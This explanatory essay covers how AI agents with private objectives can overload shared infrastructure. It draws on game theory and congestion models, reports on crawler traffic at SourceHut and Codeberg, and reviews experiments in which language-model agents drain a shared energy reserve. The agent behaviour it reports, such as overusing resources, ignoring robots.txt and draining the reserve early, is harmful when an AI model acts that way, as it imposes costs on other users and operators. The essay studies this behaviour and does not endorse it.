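# Individual and Collective Objectives for AI Agents That Share Infrastructure

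## What separates an agent's own reward from the welfare of the system?

An AI agent is a program, now usually containing a large language model, that pursues a goal in a loop: it plans a step, acts through its tools, observes the result, and repeats. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, treats this loop as what makes a system an agent. Most agents work for one user or company, and their developers judge them mostly by whether they finish that user's job. But agents usually share model services, web interfaces, roads and batteries with agents working for other people, and even if each does its own job well, together they can slow down, exhaust or crash these shared resources. Economists have long asked whether better objectives can prevent this, and recent experiments with language models have reopened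 the question.

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) opens with an example in which many AI assistants, each working for a different user, share a rate-limited interface, which refuses requests above a fixed rate. The assistants are anonymous and cannot talk to each other. An assistant whose request fails can wait a few seconds or retry immediately, and retrying immediately gives its user a better chance of being served. But when all the assistants do this, the interface has to turn away many extra requests and everyone's job takes longer.

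The interface here is a shared resource: several agents use it, and one agent's use can leave less of it, or a slower version of it, for the rest. Its capacity, written C, is the most demand it can serve in one period. A period in which total demand exceeds C is an overload, so with C at 100 requests a second, sixty assistants sending two requests each are enough to cause one. An assistant's local reward is whatever somebody tells, trains or pays it to achieve, in this case its own user's job, done soon. System welfare measures how well the whole population does. Willis and colleagues simply add up every agent's payoff in every round:

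U = Σₜ Σᵢ πᵢ,ₜ

where πᵢ,ₜ is the payoff of agent i in round t. Other researchers count completed jobs instead.

The delay that one assistant's retry causes other users is an externality, a harm or benefit to others that the agent's own reward leaves out. Suppose system welfare is the sum of everyone's payoffs, and an action changes the agent's own payoff by *a* and everyone else's combined payoff by *e*. Welfare then changes by *a + e*, so the externality *e* is the difference between the change in welfare and the change in the agent's own payoff. An agent that considers only *a* will lower welfare whenever *a* is positive and *a + e* is negative.

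### Two ways to get a bad outcome

Suppose there are just two assistants, A and B, and both their requests have failed. The payoffs below are invented for illustration, and each cell lists A's payoff first.

| | B waits | B retries at once |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A retries at once** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B waits, A gets 4 by retrying and 3 by waiting. If B retries, A gets 2 by retrying and 1 by waiting. A therefore does better by retrying whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both retry and get 2 each, when they would get 3 each if both waited. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no agent can gain by changing its own choice alone. Each retry increases the agent's own reward by 1 and reduces the other agent's reward by 2 (*a* = 1, *e* = −2). An incentive failure is a bad collective outcome that persists because each agent gains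 from the action that harms the group. This table is an example, known in game theory as the prisoner's dilemma.

Larger groups can weaken each player's private incentive to contribute. In the public goods game, one of the games that Willis and colleagues use, each of *n* players either keeps one unit or contributes it to a pot, which is multiplied by *k* and divided equally among all players. A player who contributes a unit gets *k/n* of a unit back. With *k* = 2, that is half a unit in a group of four and about 0.03 of a unit in a group of 64, although the group receives two units for each one contributed in both cases.

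Suppose agents A and B each have a job to run, and there are two servers, each able to handle one job at a time. If both jobs go to the same server, neither finishes.

| | B picks server 1 | B picks server 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **A picks server 1** | 0, 0 | 3, 3 |
| **A picks server 2** | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |

Suppose both agents pick server 1, perhaps because they run on the same model and read documentation that lists server 1 first. Neither gains from the collision, and either would get 3 if it alone moved to server 2. The collision is therefore not a Nash equilibrium, while the two cells where the agents use different servers are. But if both reason this way and move, they collide again on server 2. This is a coordination failure, a bad outcome that arises because the agents' choices do not fit together, even though some of them could gain by choosing differently.

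The two kinds of failure need different remedies. In the first table, subtracting 2 from an agent's payoff for each retry makes waiting the better choice whatever the other agent does (3 against 2, or 1 against 0). In the server table, subtracting 2 for every job lowers each payoff by 2 and leaves the agents as undecided as before. Giving them a group objective doesn't help either, because their individual objectives already agree with it. They need a way to make different choices from each other, such as an assigned number or a message. Without a penalty, the retrying assistants would still gain by retrying even if an operator told each one exactly how the other would behave.

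A rough test is whether each agent would change its choice after seeing what the others did. It would in the server case but not in the retry case.

Some situations involve both incentive failure and coordination failure. In the collective risk game, also from Willis and colleagues, players receive a benefit worth 2 only if at least half of the group give up one unit each. When nobody contributes, the failure is one of incentives, because a lone contribution achieves nothing in a group of four or more and so no player has a reason to start. When the group misses the threshold by a single player, the failure is one of coordination. Nearly half of the members then contribute for no benefit, which gives the lowest total of any outcome in the game, although any player who held back could have given up 1 unit and gained 2.

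### Where an objective can be set

An agent's objective can be set in at least three places: the prompt, the reward that developers use in training, and the payoff or budget that the environment applies.

The prompt is the easiest to change. Willis and colleagues asked three language models to write strategies for games with fixed rules and payoffs, using a word like "altruistic" or "prosocial" in some requests and one like "selfish" or "opportunistic" in others. In the public goods game, strategies from one model, Claude Haiku 4.5, contributed 68% of the time under the group-minded words and 8% under the selfish ones, averaged over all possible histories of opponents' moves in a short four-player game. Wording can therefore change behaviour a lot, but it did not change what the behaviour earned, which matters once people can compare results. When Willis and colleagues simulated users who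 copy the set-ups of peers with higher payoffs, the selfish instructions came to dominate in all three games in groups of 64.

The training reward acts earlier and affects the agent more deeply. Reid and colleagues attribute much of the recent progress in agents to techniques such as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which training strengthens behaviour that passes an automatic check, such as whether a piece of code runs. Such a check scores one agent on one task. The score doesn't include the load that the agent put on somebody else's server unless the developer adds a term for it. Willis and colleagues list training toward prosocial outcomes among the things researchers still have to test in their setting.

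The agent or its owner also has actual gains and costs. Since June 2026, for instance, each use of Copilot, GitHub's coding assistant, has drawn down a balance of credits, whether or not any prompt mentions the balance.

Stating a penalty in a prompt is different from charging it. Suppose an operator writes "each retry costs you 2 points" in the prompt, but nobody deducts the points. The agent may well wait, but only because it follows instructions. The payoffs in the retry table are still 4 and 3, and a rival whose operator deletes the line still gets ahead. Now suppose the interface bills for each retry, but the prompt doesn't mention it. The charge is real, but a language-model agent can't respond to it until somebody shows it the bill, retrains it or replaces it. An experiment that only states the penalty measures how well models follow instructions, which is worth knowing, but it is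 weak evidence about how a real charge would work.

*Social Impact*, a section of an online AI textbook, gives an example that shows how much the deduction can matter. In it, 100 people each choose between driving and walking. Driving is worth 10 to the driver but does 100 of damage, spread evenly over everybody, while walking is worth 1. A driver bears only 1 unit of the damage, so driving nets 9 and beats walking regardless of what the others do. If all 100 drive, each ends up at −90. A tax of 99, equal to the damage each driver does to the other 99 people, lowers the private value of driving from 9 to −90, so everyone walks. The textbook adds that people in this example still want to drive, so somebody has to persuade them to accept the tax. Somebody also has to collect it, because announcing the tax without collecting it would leave driving worth 9.

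Most proposals for preventing overload act on one or the other of these places. A group goal, set in the prompt or in training, makes the agent count other users' payoffs along with its own, so that *e* enters its decision. A congestion charge leaves the agent's self-interest unchanged but deducts the cost of the delay from its reward or budget. A capacity-aware prompt describes the resource's limits, its current load or the likely behaviour of other users. It changes neither goals nor payoffs, so it seems better suited to the server problem than to the retry problem.

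### Crawlers on small code-hosting sites

The best-documented real case of AI systems overloading something they share involves crawlers, which are simpler programs than agents. Crawlers fetch web pages in bulk, and companies that train language models use them to collect text and code. In March 2025, the founder of SourceHut, a small site where programmers store and build software, published *Please stop externalizing your costs directly into my face* (DeVault, 2025). He reported dozens of brief outages a week and said that fending off crawlers took between 20% and 100% of his working time in any given week. The crawlers ignored robots.txt, the file in which a site states what automated visitors may fetch. They requested the pages that took the server the most work to produce, such as the line-by-line history of each file, and they came from tens of thousands of addresses, each making no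 more than one request in any period he tried to measure. His countermeasures sometimes affected real users too, because he could not always tell them from bots. Ryabitsev-Prime, an administrator at kernel.org, which hosts the source code of Linux, reported similar problems on his own servers.

As the title of his post suggests, DeVault saw this as a problem of externalities. The crawler's operator gets the data, while the site pays for the computing and loses working days. SourceHut had faced a similar problem around 2021, when people used its free build service to mine cryptocurrency. It responded by requiring payment, a charge that changed the miners' payoff whatever they thought of the policy. It tried something similar against the crawlers. A month after the first post, DeVault (2025) noted in *You cannot have our user's data* that parts of the site were now behind Anubis, a program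 that makes a visitor's browser solve a small computing puzzle before it can see the page. A person hardly notices this work, but it adds up for someone fetching millions of pages.

This seems to have been partly an incentive failure. *Protecting our FLOSS commons from LLMs*, published in the summer of 2026 by Codeberg, a non-profit host with the same troubles, points out that anyone can copy a whole project for free with a single command, `git clone`. The crawlers instead open every page, including every filtered view of an issue list and every old version of a file that never changed, and the resulting database queries slow the site for everyone. Their operators could have got the same code while putting far less load on Codeberg. They probably gain little from crawling page by page beyond saving the effort of writing a better crawler, so even a modest charge might change their minds.

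These accounts come from people who openly dislike the AI industry, and outsiders cannot check how much traffic each company sent because the crawlers disguise themselves. But the people reporting the outages observed them first-hand, so the case is good evidence that externalities of this kind do real damage. Because a crawler mostly follows a fixed program, we can infer little from the case about what a language model would choose in the same position.

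The same operators have since begun to complain about agents themselves. Codeberg describes projects with one developer, hardly any users and a lot of AI-written code that use as many resources as some of its largest community projects, or more. Its members voted 358 to 144 to restrict such projects. In August 2026, SourceHut (2026) went further and announced a ban on new AI-assisted work. It said that these projects tend to use far more build time than others and can lead to outages, but that politics and ethics weighed more in the decision than server load.

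### Coding agents on GitHub

GitHub is a much larger host, and it sells coding agents itself, so it has no obvious motive to exaggerate the trouble they cause. In April 2026, GitHub (2026) said its load was rising mainly because agentic software development had grown since December. In October 2025 it had started work to expand capacity tenfold, and by February it was planning for thirtyfold. According to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026), agents wrote the first draft of more than 40% of the code changes proposed on the site in September, up from 17% in March.

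On August 17 traffic reached a new peak, a component in one data centre failed to scale with it, and much of the site was slow or returning errors for nearly eight hours. During the recovery, a problem arose that looks much like the retrying assistants. According to the incident report from GitHub (2026), slow replies from one internal service triggered a bug in VS Code, a widely used code editor, that made the editor resend failed requests repeatedly. Traffic to the service that issues access tokens for Copilot rose from its usual 7,000–9,000 requests a second to between 70,000 and 100,000. Engineers had to block the requests and then let them back in gradually before the service could recover.

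Faulty software caused the amplification here, not a decision by any agent to retry, and GitHub has not said how much of that day's peak came from agents. The incident supports the claim that retries can multiply demand about tenfold just when capacity is short, but it does not show whether agents with a free choice would behave the same way. GitHub's response did not depend on whether they would, since the company said in *The August 17 outage, and the work ahead* (2026) that it was putting limits and budgets on retries between its services. This fix is outside the agents, as is the scheduler that *HiveMind* (2026) places between a group of agents and the model interface they share.

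## Why does maximising local reward lead to overuse?

The two assistants in the retry example each gain by retrying, but both end up worse off. The same thing can happen among any number of users. In the best-known account, *The Tragedy of the Commons*, Hardin (1968) imagined a pasture open to everybody, on which each herdsman tries to keep as many animals as he can. This may do no harm for centuries, because war, poaching and disease keep the herds small. But once the herds reach the limit of what the land can carry, a herdsman who adds another animal gets everything that animal earns, while all the herdsmen share the loss from overgrazing. Each herdsman therefore keeps adding animals until together they ruin the pasture.

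*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the equivalent among AI agents "competitive resource overreach". Each agent's utility rises with the amount it requests, each requests whatever is best for itself, and the requests add up to more than the capacity C. In the model in *Socially-Weighted Alignment* (Mumcu and Yilmaz, 2026), agents cause an overload even when they suffer from it.

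### The congestion model

In this model, *n* agents share a resource with capacity C. Agent *i* demands an amount xᵢ, between zero and some maximum, and X is the total of all demands. The agent receives

Rᵢ = xᵢ − (β/n) · max(0, X − C)

The first term is the agent's benefit from its own use. The second is zero while total demand stays within capacity. Above capacity, each excess unit does a total damage of β, which the agents share equally. Mumcu and Yilmaz assume that β is greater than 1.

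Suppose the resource is already overloaded and agent *i* demands one more unit. It gains 1 from using the unit, and its share of the damage grows by β/n, so its own reward changes by

1 − β/n

For the effect on the group, add up everybody's rewards. Under overload the sum is W = X − β(X − C), so the extra unit changes it by

1 − β

If β lies between 1 and *n*, the agent gains from the extra unit but the group loses. The externality is −β(n − 1)/n, the part of the damage that falls on the other agents.

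Below capacity, the individual and collective objectives don't conflict, because an extra unit adds 1 to the agent's reward and 1 to the group's. The group therefore does best when total demand is exactly C. But an agent gains from every extra unit whether total demand is below or above C, so it demands the maximum whatever the others demand. The game's only Nash equilibrium is for every agent to demand the maximum.

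The result changes if β is outside that range. If β is below 1, the extra use is worth more than the damage it causes, so overload benefits the group as a whole. When β is above *n*, even an agent's own share of the damage exceeds its gain, so total demand stops at C although each agent considers only its own reward. The agents may still divide the capacity very unevenly.

Adding agents makes restraint less attractive because each agent bears a smaller share of the harm it causes. With β = 1.6, a sole user loses 0.6 by going one unit over capacity. An agent that does the same gains 0.2 if it is one of two users, 0.68 if it is one of five, and about 0.97 if it is one of fifty. The group loses 0.6 in every case. The arithmetic is the same as in the public goods game, with β in place of the multiplier *k*.

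Strictly, overuse depends on the number of separate interests, which can be smaller than the number of agents. An operator that runs *m* of the *n* agents and adds up their rewards gains 1 − mβ/n from another unit. With five agents and β = 1.6, an operator that runs three of them still gains 0.04, but one that runs four loses 0.28 and would hold back.

The dilution also depends on assuming that the damage per excess unit stays at β however many agents there are. This suits a fixed loss that the agents split, like a repair bill. It suits a queue less well, because everyone waiting loses the full delay. If each excess unit reduces every agent's reward by *d*, an agent's gain from demanding another unit is 1 − *d* in a group of any size, while the group's gain is 1 − *nd*. Adding agents then leaves each agent's incentive to overuse unchanged but increases the harm that overuse does to the group.

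### Five agents sharing twenty units

Mumcu and Yilmaz used five agents, a capacity of 20 and β = 1.6 in their main simulation. Suppose no agent can demand more than 10. If all five demand 10, total demand is 50, which is 30 over capacity. Each agent's share of the damage is (1.6/5) × 30 = 9.6, which leaves it with 0.4.

| Demands | Total demand | Reward of each agent | Sum of rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
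| All five demand 10 | 50 | 0.4 | 2 |
| One demands 4, four demand 10 | 44 | −3.68 for the one, 2.32 for each of the four | 5.6 |
| One demands 10, four demand 4 | 26 | 8.08 for the one, 2.08 for each of the four | 16.4 |
| All five demand 4 | 20 | 4 | 20 |

All five would get ten times as much if they all demanded 4. But an agent that cuts its demand from 10 to 4 on its own falls from 0.4 to −3.68, while each of the others gains 1.92. Starting with everyone at 4 doesn't help, because the first agent to go back to 10 raises its reward from 4 to 8.08. This is an incentive failure, since an agent that knew all these numbers would still demand 10. If the maximum demand were 11, rewards at equilibrium would sum to −1, so the agents would do better if nobody used the resource.

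The table follows from the payoffs, and the simulation adds little evidence that language models would behave this way. In the simulation, a language model helps to propose demands, and a formula then picks the one with the highest score. When the formula gives no weight to group welfare, the score is the size of the demand, so the formula picks the largest one and the agents overload the resource, whatever the model would have chosen by itself. Mumcu and Yilmaz calculate how much weight the objective must give group welfare to remove the incentive to overuse.

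### Two roads

Agents can also overuse a resource when the total amount of work is fixed and they only choose where to send it. The standard example is a traffic problem that the economist Arthur Pigou described in 1920. *Pigou, Knight, Diminishing Returns, and Optimal Pigouvian Congestion Tolls* (McDonald, 2013) reprints the passage. Two roads join the same two places, and drivers spread themselves so that both roads are equally troublesome. Moving a few carts off one road might greatly help the carts that remain and hardly slow traffic on the other.

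Pigou gave no numbers, and he used the roads as an example in an argument about the output of industries with rising costs. The economist Frank Knight showed in 1924 that the example did not support that argument, partly by pointing out that a private owner of the crowded road would charge an efficient toll. Pigou dropped the example from later editions of his book. Transport economists returned to it in the 1950s, because most real roads are free to use and get crowded.

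*How Bad is Selfish Routing?* (Roughgarden and Tardos, 2001) gives a version with numbers. Drivers choose between a wide road that always takes one hour and a narrow road that takes *x* hours when a share *x* of the drivers use it. There are so many drivers that no one driver noticeably affects the travel time. As long as anyone is on the wide road, the narrow one is faster, so drivers keep switching until all of them are on the narrow road and the trip takes everyone an hour.

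A planner could do better. If a share *x* of the drivers take the narrow road, the average time is

x · x + (1 − x) · 1 = 1 − x + x²

which is lowest at x = 1/2, where it equals 3/4. Half the drivers then take an hour, as they did before, and the other half take thirty minutes. Nobody is worse off than at equilibrium. But the drivers on the wide road can see that the narrow one is faster, and if they are free to switch, they will.

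The gap arises because drivers compare only their own travel times, *x* hours on the narrow road and one hour on the wide road, and ignore the delay they cause others, which is an externality. An extra driver on the narrow road spends *x* hours there and adds another *x* hours in total to the journeys of the drivers already on it. Together, that is 2*x* hours, which exceeds the one hour on the wide road once more than half the drivers are on the narrow one.

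### How bad can it get?

*Worst-case Equilibria* (Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou, 1999) proposed measuring such losses by the ratio between the worst Nash equilibrium and the social optimum. Researchers now call this ratio the price of anarchy. In the two-road example, it is 1 divided by 3/4, or 4/3.

Roughgarden and Tardos proved that total delay at equilibrium is at most 4/3 of the minimum possible in a road network of any size, if the delay on each road is a linear function ax + b of its traffic x. Take an equilibrium with total delay D, and imagine halving the traffic on every road. On a road that now carries x/2, one more driver would experience a delay of ax/2 + b and add ax/2 to the other drivers' total delay. The sum is ax + b, which is the delay each driver had on this road at the original equilibrium. At that equilibrium, all the routes in use take equally long and no other route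 is faster. In the halved network, an extra driver would therefore add the same total delay on any of those routes, and no less on any other, so the halved traffic is already arranged to minimise total delay.

This arrangement has a total delay of at least D/4, because halving the traffic cuts each ax² to a quarter and each bx to a half. When the other half of the drivers return, each adds at least as much delay as a driver had at equilibrium, even if a planner rearranges everybody, so together they add at least D/2. Any routing of the full traffic therefore has a total delay of at least 3D/4, so the equilibrium delay D is at most 4/3 of the minimum.

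The one-third bound on the loss depends on delays rising gently as traffic increases. Suppose the narrow road takes x¹⁰ hours, so it is fast until nearly full. Everyone still ends up on it, and the trip still takes an hour. But moving about 21% of the drivers to the wide road would bring the average down to 0.28 hours. As the power increases, the best average approaches zero while the equilibrium stays at one hour, so the price of anarchy has no upper limit.

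Computing services look more like this steep case, since a server may respond quickly at moderate load and very slowly when it is almost full. Roughgarden and Tardos give a weaker guarantee that covers steep delays, as long as they rise continuously. Total delay at equilibrium is never more than the total delay of twice as much traffic under optimal routing. Spare capacity also limits the excess delay. If a fraction *s* of every link stays unused, the delay is at most ½(1 + 1/√s) times the optimal delay, according to lecture slides by Roughgarden (2009). This bound is 1.5 with a quarter of the capacity free and about 2.1 with a tenth free.

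Neither model has a hard limit beyond which requests fail. Correa, Schulz and Stier-Moses (2004) note in *Selfish Routing in Capacitated Networks* that the original bound is for networks without such limits. A rate-limited interface has one, so the 4/3 bound doesn't automatically apply to it.

### Braess's paradox

In 1968 Dietrich Braess found that adding a road can slow everyone down. *On a Paradox of Traffic Planning* (Braess, Nagurney and Wakolbinger, 2005) gives his example in English. Six units of traffic go from A to Z, through either B or C. The roads from A to B and from C to Z crowd easily, and take 10*x* minutes when they carry *x* units of traffic. The roads from B to Z and from A to C take 50 + *x* minutes. Three units take each route, so every trip takes 30 + 53 = 83 minutes.

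A planner now opens a link from B to C that takes 10 + x minutes. The first driver to go A–B–C–Z needs only about 70 minutes, and others follow. Traffic settles with two units on each of the three routes, and every trip takes 92 minutes. The new route uses both roads that crowd easily, whereas the old routes use only one each. Nobody can save time by switching back alone, but everyone would save nine minutes if the link closed.

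The effect occurs only at moderate traffic levels. With two units of traffic, everybody uses the link and trips get shorter, from 61 minutes to 52. With 20 units, the two crowded roads are so slow that nobody wants to use both, and the link stays empty. Roughgarden and Tardos give another version where the new link raises everyone's travel time from 3/2 to 2, a ratio of 4/3, which is the worst possible when delays are linear. An operator who adds a fast connection between shared services can't assume that agents choosing their own routes will finish sooner.

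### Where real agents differ

In the congestion model, an agent gains 1 from every additional unit, up to its maximum. This fits agents that can nearly always use more, such as a coding agent that can run further attempts in parallel and keep the best one. But many jobs need only a limited amount. An assistant that needs three requests to finish its user's job gains nothing from a fourth, and if all the jobs together fit within capacity, the agents have no reason to overuse it. Mumcu and Yilmaz also assume identical agents, and acknowledge that agents in real systems often have different roles and affect what they share differently.

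The routing results assume a great many users, each with a tiny share of the traffic, who know the delays exactly. Roughgarden and Tardos relaxed both assumptions. If drivers notice a faster route only when the difference exceeds 10%, the guarantee about twice the traffic weakens by a factor of only about 1.22. The guarantee also holds unchanged with just a few users, provided each can split its traffic over several routes. But if each must send all its traffic along one route, and delays rise steeply near capacity, two users can get stuck in an equilibrium that is arbitrarily worse than the optimum. An agent that has to send one large job to one server is in this position.

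The price of anarchy also depends on the assumption that users reach an equilibrium, an objection that Roughgarden raised in the same slides. Language-model agents don't always reach one. In *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior in Dynamic Routing*, Goodyear, Guo and Johari (2025) had them play a repeated game on Braess's network, modelled on an experiment in which human players had approached equilibrium over many rounds. The researchers described past rounds to the agents in eight ways. Play was steadier and closer to equilibrium when agents saw a summary instead of the full transcript, their own past choices instead of everyone's, and how much they had lost by not taking the best route instead of their raw payoffs. With other descriptions, agents departed far from equilibrium or kept changing routes. The agents that best fitted the theory had some help, because telling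 an agent what it lost does part of the calculation for it.

Agents that meet repeatedly may also have reasons for restraint that they wouldn't have in a single round. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) had agents running on Google's Gemini Pro bid for shares of a fixed capacity. Each agent paid its bid and received a share in proportion to it. In their two-agent example, each agent bids 0.5 and earns 0.5 at the Nash equilibrium, but if both bid 0.1, they get the same shares and each earns 0.9. Bidding too high wastes the agents' money but doesn't overload the capacity, so the game tests the incentive to overuse a shared resource without the physical damage.

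Agents prompted to maximise their payoff in the current round and ignore the future converged on the Nash equilibrium. Another prompt gave them ten rounds, explained that lower bids would benefit everyone, and advised them to bid low as a signal and to punish opponents who took advantage. Two agents given this prompt lowered their bids and came close to the best joint outcome. This is weak evidence that agents would discover cooperation unaided, since the prompt practically told them how. Given a goal over many rounds but no such advice, agents changed their actions only slowly, and where they ended up depended on their first moves. In larger groups, even agents with the advice fell short of the best joint outcomes if they could see only the total of all bids. Anonymous assistants sharing an interface would usually know no more than that about each other, and often less.

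## Do language-model agents with private goals preserve a shared resource?

In the congestion model, an overload does no damage beyond the period in which it happens. With many real resources, overuse also affects later periods. If users empty a battery tonight, they start tomorrow with an empty battery, so even a selfish user has some reason to hold back. *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language-model agents act on that reason. Most groups of agents in GovSim, a 2024 simulation, had failed to preserve a renewable resource, and Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues wanted to know when depletion begins and whether the agents could have avoided it.

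### Four agents and an energy reserve

In each run, four copies of one model managed the electricity of four users who also produced power. Each agent had a surplus of 7.25 kilowatt-hours (kWh) by day, which it could store in its own battery or give to a shared reserve. At night it needed 10 kWh, including 3 kWh of flexible use that it could switch off. It used its own battery first and could request the rest from the reserve. If requests exceeded the reserve, every agent got the same fraction of its request and bought the remainder from the grid at a high price. Once the agents had used their batteries' initial charge, each was 2.75 kWh short per night, or 11 kWh for all four.

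The reserve has a capacity K of 60 kWh, starts half full and refills each day. When it holds S kWh, it gains

r · S · (1 − S/K)

where r sets the speed of regrowth. The gain is zero when the reserve is empty or full, and it peaks at rK/4 when the reserve is half full. Biologists use this formula for fish stocks. Real batteries don't regrow this way, so the experiment is really about something like a fishery, measured in kilowatt-hours. Heavy use and deep discharge also wear the reserve out, which lowers K.

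The demand-to-yield ratio compares the agents' nightly need with peak regrowth:

ρ = 11 / (rK/4)

The researchers changed only r in the main series. At ρ = 0.8, peak regrowth is 13.75 kWh a day, which is more than the agents need. At ρ = 1.2, it is 9.17 kWh, so the agents will run the reserve down if they take all they need every night. They can still preserve it if each switches off about half a kilowatt-hour of its flexible demand.

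The researchers told each agent to keep its own supply going throughout the run. They warned it that drawing the reserve down heavily would reduce future capacity for everyone, including itself. They did not ask it to cooperate or to protect the reserve. Agents saw the current level of the reserve and the expected inflow, but they could not communicate and had no record of earlier rounds. Each model completed ten runs of 24 rounds in each condition.

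The reserve gap measures depletion as the average nightly shortfall below half of current capacity over the run, expressed as a fraction of that half. Nights without a shortfall count as zero. A gap of 0 means the reserve never closed below half full, and a gap of 1 would mean it was empty every night.

| Model | ρ = 0.8 | ρ = 1.0 | ρ = 1.1 | ρ = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0 | 0 | 0.132 | 0.394 |
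| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 0 | 0.005 | 0.241 | 0.455 |
| Grok-4.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.355 | 0.576 |

All three models preserved the reserve while regrowth could cover their needs, but depleted it when regrowth fell short. At ρ = 1.2, the reserve became practically empty in 29 of 30 runs. The agents bore the cost themselves, making at least 93% of their grid purchases in the second half of the run.

The results at ρ = 0.8 and 1.0 show that nothing in the prompt leads agents to drain the reserve regardless of supply. These results are not evidence of restraint, though, because an agent that simply takes what it needs does no harm at those levels.

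### Would selfish planners have drained it too?

Perhaps any self-interested user would have done the same. To find out, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues computed what ideal decision makers would do under the same rules. They scored each round by the power an agent has to buy from the grid, *f*, and the demand it switches off, *c*, which counts half as much:

uₜ = −(fₜ + ½cₜ)

An agent's total is then

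U = Σₜ γᵗ uₜ

where γ, the discount factor, sets how much later rounds count. With γ = 0.95, a loss twelve rounds from now weighs 54% as much as a loss today. With γ = 0.90, it weighs 28%.

In the social-planner benchmark, a single decision maker chooses one policy for all four agents and counts everyone's welfare. In the open-access benchmark, each agent chooses the policy that is best for itself given what the others do, which leads to an approximate Nash equilibrium. The planner prevents any reserve gap at every ρ in the table above, even with γ = 0.90. For self-interested agents, the gap depends on how much they value the future:

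| Discount factor γ | Open-access gap at ρ = 1.1 | Open-access gap at ρ = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.356 | 0.582 |
| 0.91 | 0.211 | 0.440 |
| 0.92 | 0.042 | 0.326 |
| 0.93 | 0.008 | 0.038 |
| 0.94, 0.95 and 0.99 | 0 | 0 |

A private goal does not by itself lead to depletion here, because an agent that cares enough about its own future supply has a selfish reason to preserve the reserve. At γ = 0.90, self-interested agents drain a reserve that the planner would keep, but at 0.95 that conflict disappears. These results are approximate. The calculation covered only policies that stay the same in every round, and a set of policies was counted as an equilibrium if the best deviation found gained an agent no more than about 5%. An agent might still gain from a more sophisticated selfish strategy.

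The language-model agents drained the reserve anyway. GPT's gaps fall between the open-access figures for 0.91 and 0.92, Gemini's between those for 0.90 and 0.91, and Grok's close to those for 0.90. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues conclude that the agents behaved like impatient optimisers that gave little weight to the future. They mean this as a description of what happened to the reserve, not as a measurement of how the models reason.

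Grok's results were close to what agents that never look ahead would produce. Suppose four agents each use their own battery every night and then request everything they still need. Under the experiment's equations at ρ = 1.2, they empty the reserve in round 14 and produce a gap of 0.58. Grok's runs first emptied the reserve in round 14.3 on average, and their average gap was 0.576. Grok's agents did cut their demand later. They bought 28 kWh from the grid, and without the cut they would have bought more than 100. They seem to have reacted to the shortage only after it arrived.

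A test with faster regrowth is also evidence against the agents having a fixed degree of impatience. The researchers raised r to 0.90 and total need to 16.2 kWh, which kept ρ at 1.2. The gaps grew to 0.630 for GPT and Gemini and 0.717 for Grok, so slow regrowth was not the cause of the depletion. Self-interested optimisers with γ = 0.90 would have had a gap of only 0.193 here, so the agents looked much more impatient than before, although their goal was the same.

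If the problem is a failure to look ahead, more reasoning should help, but it helped only Gemini. When the researchers set reasoning effort to high at ρ = 1.2, Gemini's gap fell from 0.455 to 0.102. GPT's rose from 0.394 to 0.463, which could be due to chance, and Grok's hardly changed. GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3.1-flash-lite are also small models, and their makers' larger ones may plan better.

### The hidden end of the run

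The benchmarks assume infinitely many rounds, but the actual runs stopped after 24, and the agents did not know when a run would end. This weakens the claim that the agents were impatient, because a discount factor can also represent the probability of another round. An agent that puts this probability at 95% expects twenty rounds in total, and one that puts it at 90% expects ten. An agent that cared fully about its future but expected a short run would therefore have the same reason to drain the reserve as an impatient one, and the prompt gave it no basis for estimating the run's length.

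*Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) corrects a related mistake in its own first version. That version compared models' play in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the prediction that players who know which round is last will defect throughout, but nobody had told the models when the game would end. If players don't know when the game will end and are confident enough that it will continue, conditional cooperation can be an equilibrium.

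Knowing when the run ends would also change the best plan for the energy reserve. Charge left after the last round is worth nothing, so even a planner serving the whole group would keep the reserve near half full for at least the first half of the run, then let everyone take what they need until it is empty at the end. This plan produces a reserve gap of roughly 0.15 to 0.2 at either level of scarcity. GPT's gap of 0.132 at ρ = 1.1 is smaller, so on its own it is poor evidence of a failure.

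The results at ρ = 1.2 are harder to justify. The gaps are at least about twice as large as the planner's, and the average reserve fell below half full between rounds 5 and 7, far too early for a sensible final run-down. Draining the reserve early also leaves the agents worse off within 24 rounds. To preserve it, the four agents need to give up less than 50 kWh in total over the whole run. If they take everything they need until the reserve is empty, they later have to cover a shortfall of more than 100 kWh by switching off load or buying energy.

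### The horizon as part of the objective

An instruction to maintain one's own supply is incomplete unless it says for how long. Two agents with the same local reward will treat a reserve differently if one plans for ten rounds and the other for a hundred. Several experiments suggest that models respond to the time horizon in an objective, though not always because they have worked out what it implies.

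*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) compared discount factors of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.99 in a donation game with no fixed end, in which a player can give up some of its own payoff to help another. Most models cooperated more when the discount factor was higher, which gives future payoffs more weight. The effect was strongest in reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

A one-sentence reminder can make a model's cooperation depend more on how its partner behaves. In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) noticed that small reasoning models playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma often calculated only the current round's payoff. They added a reminder that the best move for one round may not give the highest total over the game, but left the payoffs unchanged. One reasoning model had cooperated 53 percentage points more often with generous partners than with exploitative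 ones, and the reminder raised this difference to 80 points. It did not help an instruction-tuned model, which had hardly distinguished between partners without it.

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) tested agents in a public goods game, telling some that the game had a fixed length and others only the chance that it would continue. The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, contributed between 1.8 and 3.3 more tokens, out of 20, when the end was open. But it generally kept contributing in the last round even when told it was the last, which suggests that it reacted to the kind of game and did not reason backwards from the end. Smaller models ignored whether the game had a fixed length. All the models tested belong to the older Qwen 2.5 family.

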